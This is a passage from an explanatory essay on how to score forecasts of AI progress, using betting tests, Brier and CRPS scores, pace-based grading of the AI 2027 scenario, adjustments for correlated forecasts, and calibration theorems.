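If tickets are priced at the developer's 80%, one that pays $1 if the event happens costs 80 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 20 cents. The rival splits a $1 bet according to their own probabilities, with 30 cents on tickets that the event will happen and 70 cents on tickets that it won't. The rival's tickets pay $3.50 in total if the event doesn't happen and 37.5 cents if it does. As multiples of the original $1, these payouts are the likelihood ratios from the table, seen from the rival's side, since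 0.375 is about 1 divided by 2.7. By the developer's probabilities, the rival's expected payout is 0.8 × $0.375 + 0.2 × $3.50 = $1, the same amount they bet.

The rival could instead bet the whole dollar on failure and end with either $5 or nothing. Five times the stake is the most that any bet against a single forecast of 80% can return. For a forecast of 99%, the limit is 100 times the stake. The strongest possible evidence against a one-off forecast therefore grows with the forecaster's confidence.

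The main advantage of betting is that the questions don't have to be alike. Shafer imagines a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast the rainfall or the temperature. Someone who started with $1 and bet against those forecasts for a year or two, never risking more than their winnings, and finished with $1,000 would have strong evidence that the forecaster was bad. Here is how it might go with a developer (the forecasts are invented):

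| Developer's forecast | Developer | Rival | Happened? | Rival's $1 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its model passes a security test by June | 80% | 30% | no | $3.50 |
| Its revenue doubles this year | 60% | 70% | yes | $4.08 |
| Its robot works in ten homes by December | 50% | 10% | no | $7.35 |
| Its new data centre opens on time | 90% | 60% | yes | $4.90 |

The rival has turned the dollar into almost $5. If the developer's probabilities were right, the rival would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the money by 20, however long the betting went on. The rival can therefore stop at any time without making the result unfair. The statistician Grunwald stressed this advantage when commenting on Shafer's work.

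The evidence grows faster the more the developer and the rival disagree. If the developer always says 80% and the rival correctly says 30%, it takes about eight forecasts to multiply the money by 100. If the rival correctly says 70%, it takes about 160.

Critics have to choose their bets before they know the outcome, because anyone who looks for a model's surprising failures afterwards will almost always find one. The AI Futures Project's August model gave November's speed-up less than a 4% chance. A critic who bet on the speed-up in August at those odds would have multiplied their money by more than 25. Critics also have to count their losing bets. If a critic puts $1 on each of 20 long shots and one of them pays $20, the critic has only broken even.

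In *On Testing by Imaginary Betting*, Shafer declines to set a fixed threshold for discrediting a forecaster. He thinks the right threshold depends partly on the players' reputations, and that careful betting over many rounds is more persuasive than one lucky guess.

Crane (2020), in *The Freeroll Effect*, objects to using imaginary money. He argues that a probability claim is meaningful only if somebody risks real money at that price. In September 2020 FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden a 70% chance of winning the presidential election, while three betting sites gave him between 51% and 58%. Biden's win favoured FiveThirtyEight over the lowest of those prices by a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 to 1. Crane has a point about sincerity, because a developer may announce a number it would never back with its own money. But the likelihood ratio is the same whether or not the developer would bet, so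 a reader can still use it to judge the number.

### Scoring a range of dates

Many forecasters give a spread of possible dates. A reader can score one by picking several deadlines and working out a Brier score for each. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published dates for the arrival of an automated coder. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same chances were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Drawing straight lines between these points gives rough chances for three deadlines:

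| Deadline | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2027 | 53% | 19% |
| End of 2028 | 69% | 35% |
| End of 2029 | 86% | 50% |

If an automated coder arrives during 2028, it will have missed the first deadline and met the other two. Kokotajlo's total is then 0.53² + 0.31² + 0.14², or 0.40. These are the totals for each possible year of arrival, where lower is better:

| Arrival | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
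| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| 2028 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 2029 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Later | 1.50 | 0.41 |

With three deadlines, Lifland gets the same total whether the coder arrives in 2029 or in 2060. The continuous ranked probability score avoids this by using every possible deadline. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the forecaster gave to arrival by time $x$, and let $y$ be the actual arrival time. The score is

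$$\int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if the event had happened by $x$ and 0 otherwise. Gneiting describes this as adding up the Brier scores at all possible thresholds. If $x$ is in years, the score is too.

Someone who names a single date is scored by how many years they were off. A developer that said January 2027 scores 1.5 if the ability arrives in July 2028. This allows a fair comparison between an executive who names a date and a forecaster who gives a range. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* gives another form of the score, which is the average distance between the forecaster's possible dates and the actual date, minus half the average distance between two of the possible dates. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly from 2027 to 2031 scores 0.33 if the event comes in the middle and 1.33 if it comes at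 either end. Someone who named the middle date would score 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

The reader needs to choose a final deadline beforehand, because otherwise very late dates can dominate the score. On the straight-line reading of Lifland's forecast, the years from 2030 to 2070 would add about four years to his score even if an automated coder arrived exactly on his median date.

A conditional forecast should be scored only if its condition was met. Since August, Lifland and colleagues have forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments pause development in 2027, a scorer should void these forecasts rather than count them as misses.

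### What a reader can say while the date is open

You can score a forecast on deadlines that have passed while later ones are still open. If no automated coder exists at the end of 2027, the result will favour Lifland's August forecast over Kokotajlo's by 81 to 47, or 1.7 to 1. If one arrives before then, the result will favour Kokotajlo's by 53 to 19, or 2.8 to 1. The result at the end of 2026 will be almost no help in comparing them, because neither gave more than about a 10% chance to arrival by then.

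Scoring only the forecasts that have resolved is a mistake, because a forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true early but can't fail early. Suppose a developer gives ten abilities a 60% chance each of arriving by 2030, and three arrive in 2026. All the resolved forecasts have come true, so the developer looks too cautious, although the final count could still be three out of ten. Paleka and colleagues found that early successes like these made up at least 3.8% of one collection of questions that researchers use to test AI forecasters, and at least 10% of another. The remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now.

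The *Situational Awareness* scorecard marks Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 as "open". It also states what evidence would change its verdicts, so readers can hold the grader, as well as the forecaster, to what they wrote.

### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

*AI 2027* tells a single story and gives no probability for most of its steps, so Brier scores don't apply. Its authors instead grade it by pace, which is the speed of actual progress as a percentage of the speed in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had $500 billion valuations by June, and OpenAI reached that figure by October. Roughly two months of predicted progress took six, so the pace was about 33%.

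The figure of about 65% that Lifland and Kokotajlo gave in February 2026 depended on how they averaged 15 measurements. The last column applies each pace to the scenario's 21 months from publication to January 2027, when its AI has largely automated coding:

| Method of averaging | Pace | January 2027 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By category | 58–66% | December 2027 to April 2028 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
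| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting each prediction once raises the average. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing power companies have. Averaging by category made their own scenario look less accurate, so they probably didn't choose that method to make themselves look good.

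The grade for an individual prediction can depend just as much on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a typical path from the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace of the mistaken graph they published with the scenario.

The authors' preliminary figure for July 2026 was about 75%. The latest full grading, which Lifland and colleagues published in August, gives 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. They estimate that a pace of 75% would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% in early 2028. Some of the increase since February may come from changes in the grading. Lifland and colleagues dropped old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. The scenario had expected 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by then, and the best model scored 74.5%. But some progress was faster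 than predicted. Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. By November, as the previous section described, the authors thought AI's contribution to the speed of research was ahead of the scenario.

That contribution is hard to grade because AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate of the starting point. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. AI's contribution therefore barely grew in a year if measured from the original estimate, but grew significantly if measured from the corrected one. The group thinks the first comparison is arguably too harsh.

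The scenario's largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey its authors chose as their measure shows no increase. They now wonder whether they should have chosen another, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago, and they may be right. But the original grade should stay on the record beside any new one, because a forecaster who can replace a measure after seeing the result can make almost any prediction look correct.

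Pace is also a poor way to grade events that went in a different direction. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors know of no sign that it has done so. They also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they thought the lead was two months at most.

Graders can reach similar findings and describe them very differently. At the end of September 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the scenario was substantially vindicated and the world was only about a month behind it. Nearly six months had passed since publication, so a one-month delay means progress was at a little over 80% of the scenario's pace. That is well above the scenario authors' 65% but close to the median of their individual predictions.

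A pace below 100% doesn't make *AI 2027* a bad forecast, since its authors' median dates were later than 2027. Theaccuracy of the scenario also has to be compared with that of rival forecasts. If the true pace is 75% of the scenario's, the scenario was 1.33 times too fast. A rival forecast of half the scenario's pace would have been 1.5 times too slow, which is slightly further off.

### Why ten related forecasts count as about two

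Fifteen measurements from one scenario aren't 15 separate tests, because a single fast or slow year for AI affects most of them. If every pair of $n$ outcomes has correlation $r$, their average varies $1 + (n-1)r$ times as much as it would if they were independent. They are therefore worth about as much as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent outcomes. Ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number of them can ever count as more than two.

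Suppose a developer publishes ten forecasts of 80% on the same day, a rival gives 30% for each, and all ten events fail to happen. Multiplying the ratios gives 3.5 to the power of 10, or about 276,000 to 1 in the rival's favour, but this is right only if the events are independent. Treating them as 1.8 independent forecasts gives a rough figure of 10 to 1. A more cautious method works for any correlation. The rival splits $1 into ten equal bets placed at the same time, and each 10 cents becomes 35 cents, for a total of $3.50. By this method, the ten failures together favour the rival by 3.5 to 1, the same as a single failure.

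If the developer makes its forecasts one after another and learns each result before making the next, the rival can reinvest the winnings, and multiplying is fair even if the events are closely related. A developer that still says 80% after nine related failures has ignored those results and deserves the larger penalty. This is another reason to prefer a developer that updates its forecasts every few months to one that publishes a long list once.

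### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A forecaster can build a long record of good calibration without knowing anything about what they are forecasting. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves this by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. The opponent can make any fixed forecasting rule badly calibrated, for example by choosing rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and sunshine whenever it is 50% or more. But a forecaster who sometimes chooses at random can become as well calibrated as they like in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be.

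A forecaster can do this by using only whole percentages and recording, for each one, whether it has rained more or less often than that on the days they forecast it. It can't have rained less often than 0% or more often than 100%. So unless some percentage has been exactly right so far, there must be two neighbouring ones, such as 46% and 47%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks between them at random, with odds that make the expected errors cancel whether it rains or not. The frequency of rain recorded for each percentage then can't drift far from that percentage.

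The economist Alvaro Sandroni extended this result beyond calibration in 2003. He proved that if a test ends after a fixed number of outcomes, and someone who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass it, then an ignorant forecaster who randomises can almost certainly pass it too. A cleverer test of one forecaster alone therefore can't solve the problem.

Comparing two forecasters on the same events avoids the problem. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The Brier score adds the calibration error, which is zero for both, to a term that measures how well the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. An ignorant forecaster can reduce the calibration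 error by randomising, but that won't help them separate the days. In Shafer's betting game, the informed forecaster could bet at the other's 50% odds and double their money every day, turning $1 into more than $1,000 in ten days.

But a rival can sometimes beat a developer's Brier score without knowing about AI. Foster and Hart show that a rival can take someone else's forecasts and correct their calibration as results come in. If a developer's 90% forecasts have come true 60% of the time so far, the rival says 60% whenever the developer says 90%. The rival gets a better score, but all the skill in separating likely events from unlikely ones is the developer's. A forecaster can also match a well-informed forecaster's score by copying their published probability. To prevent both problems, each forecaster has to record a probability before seeing the other's.
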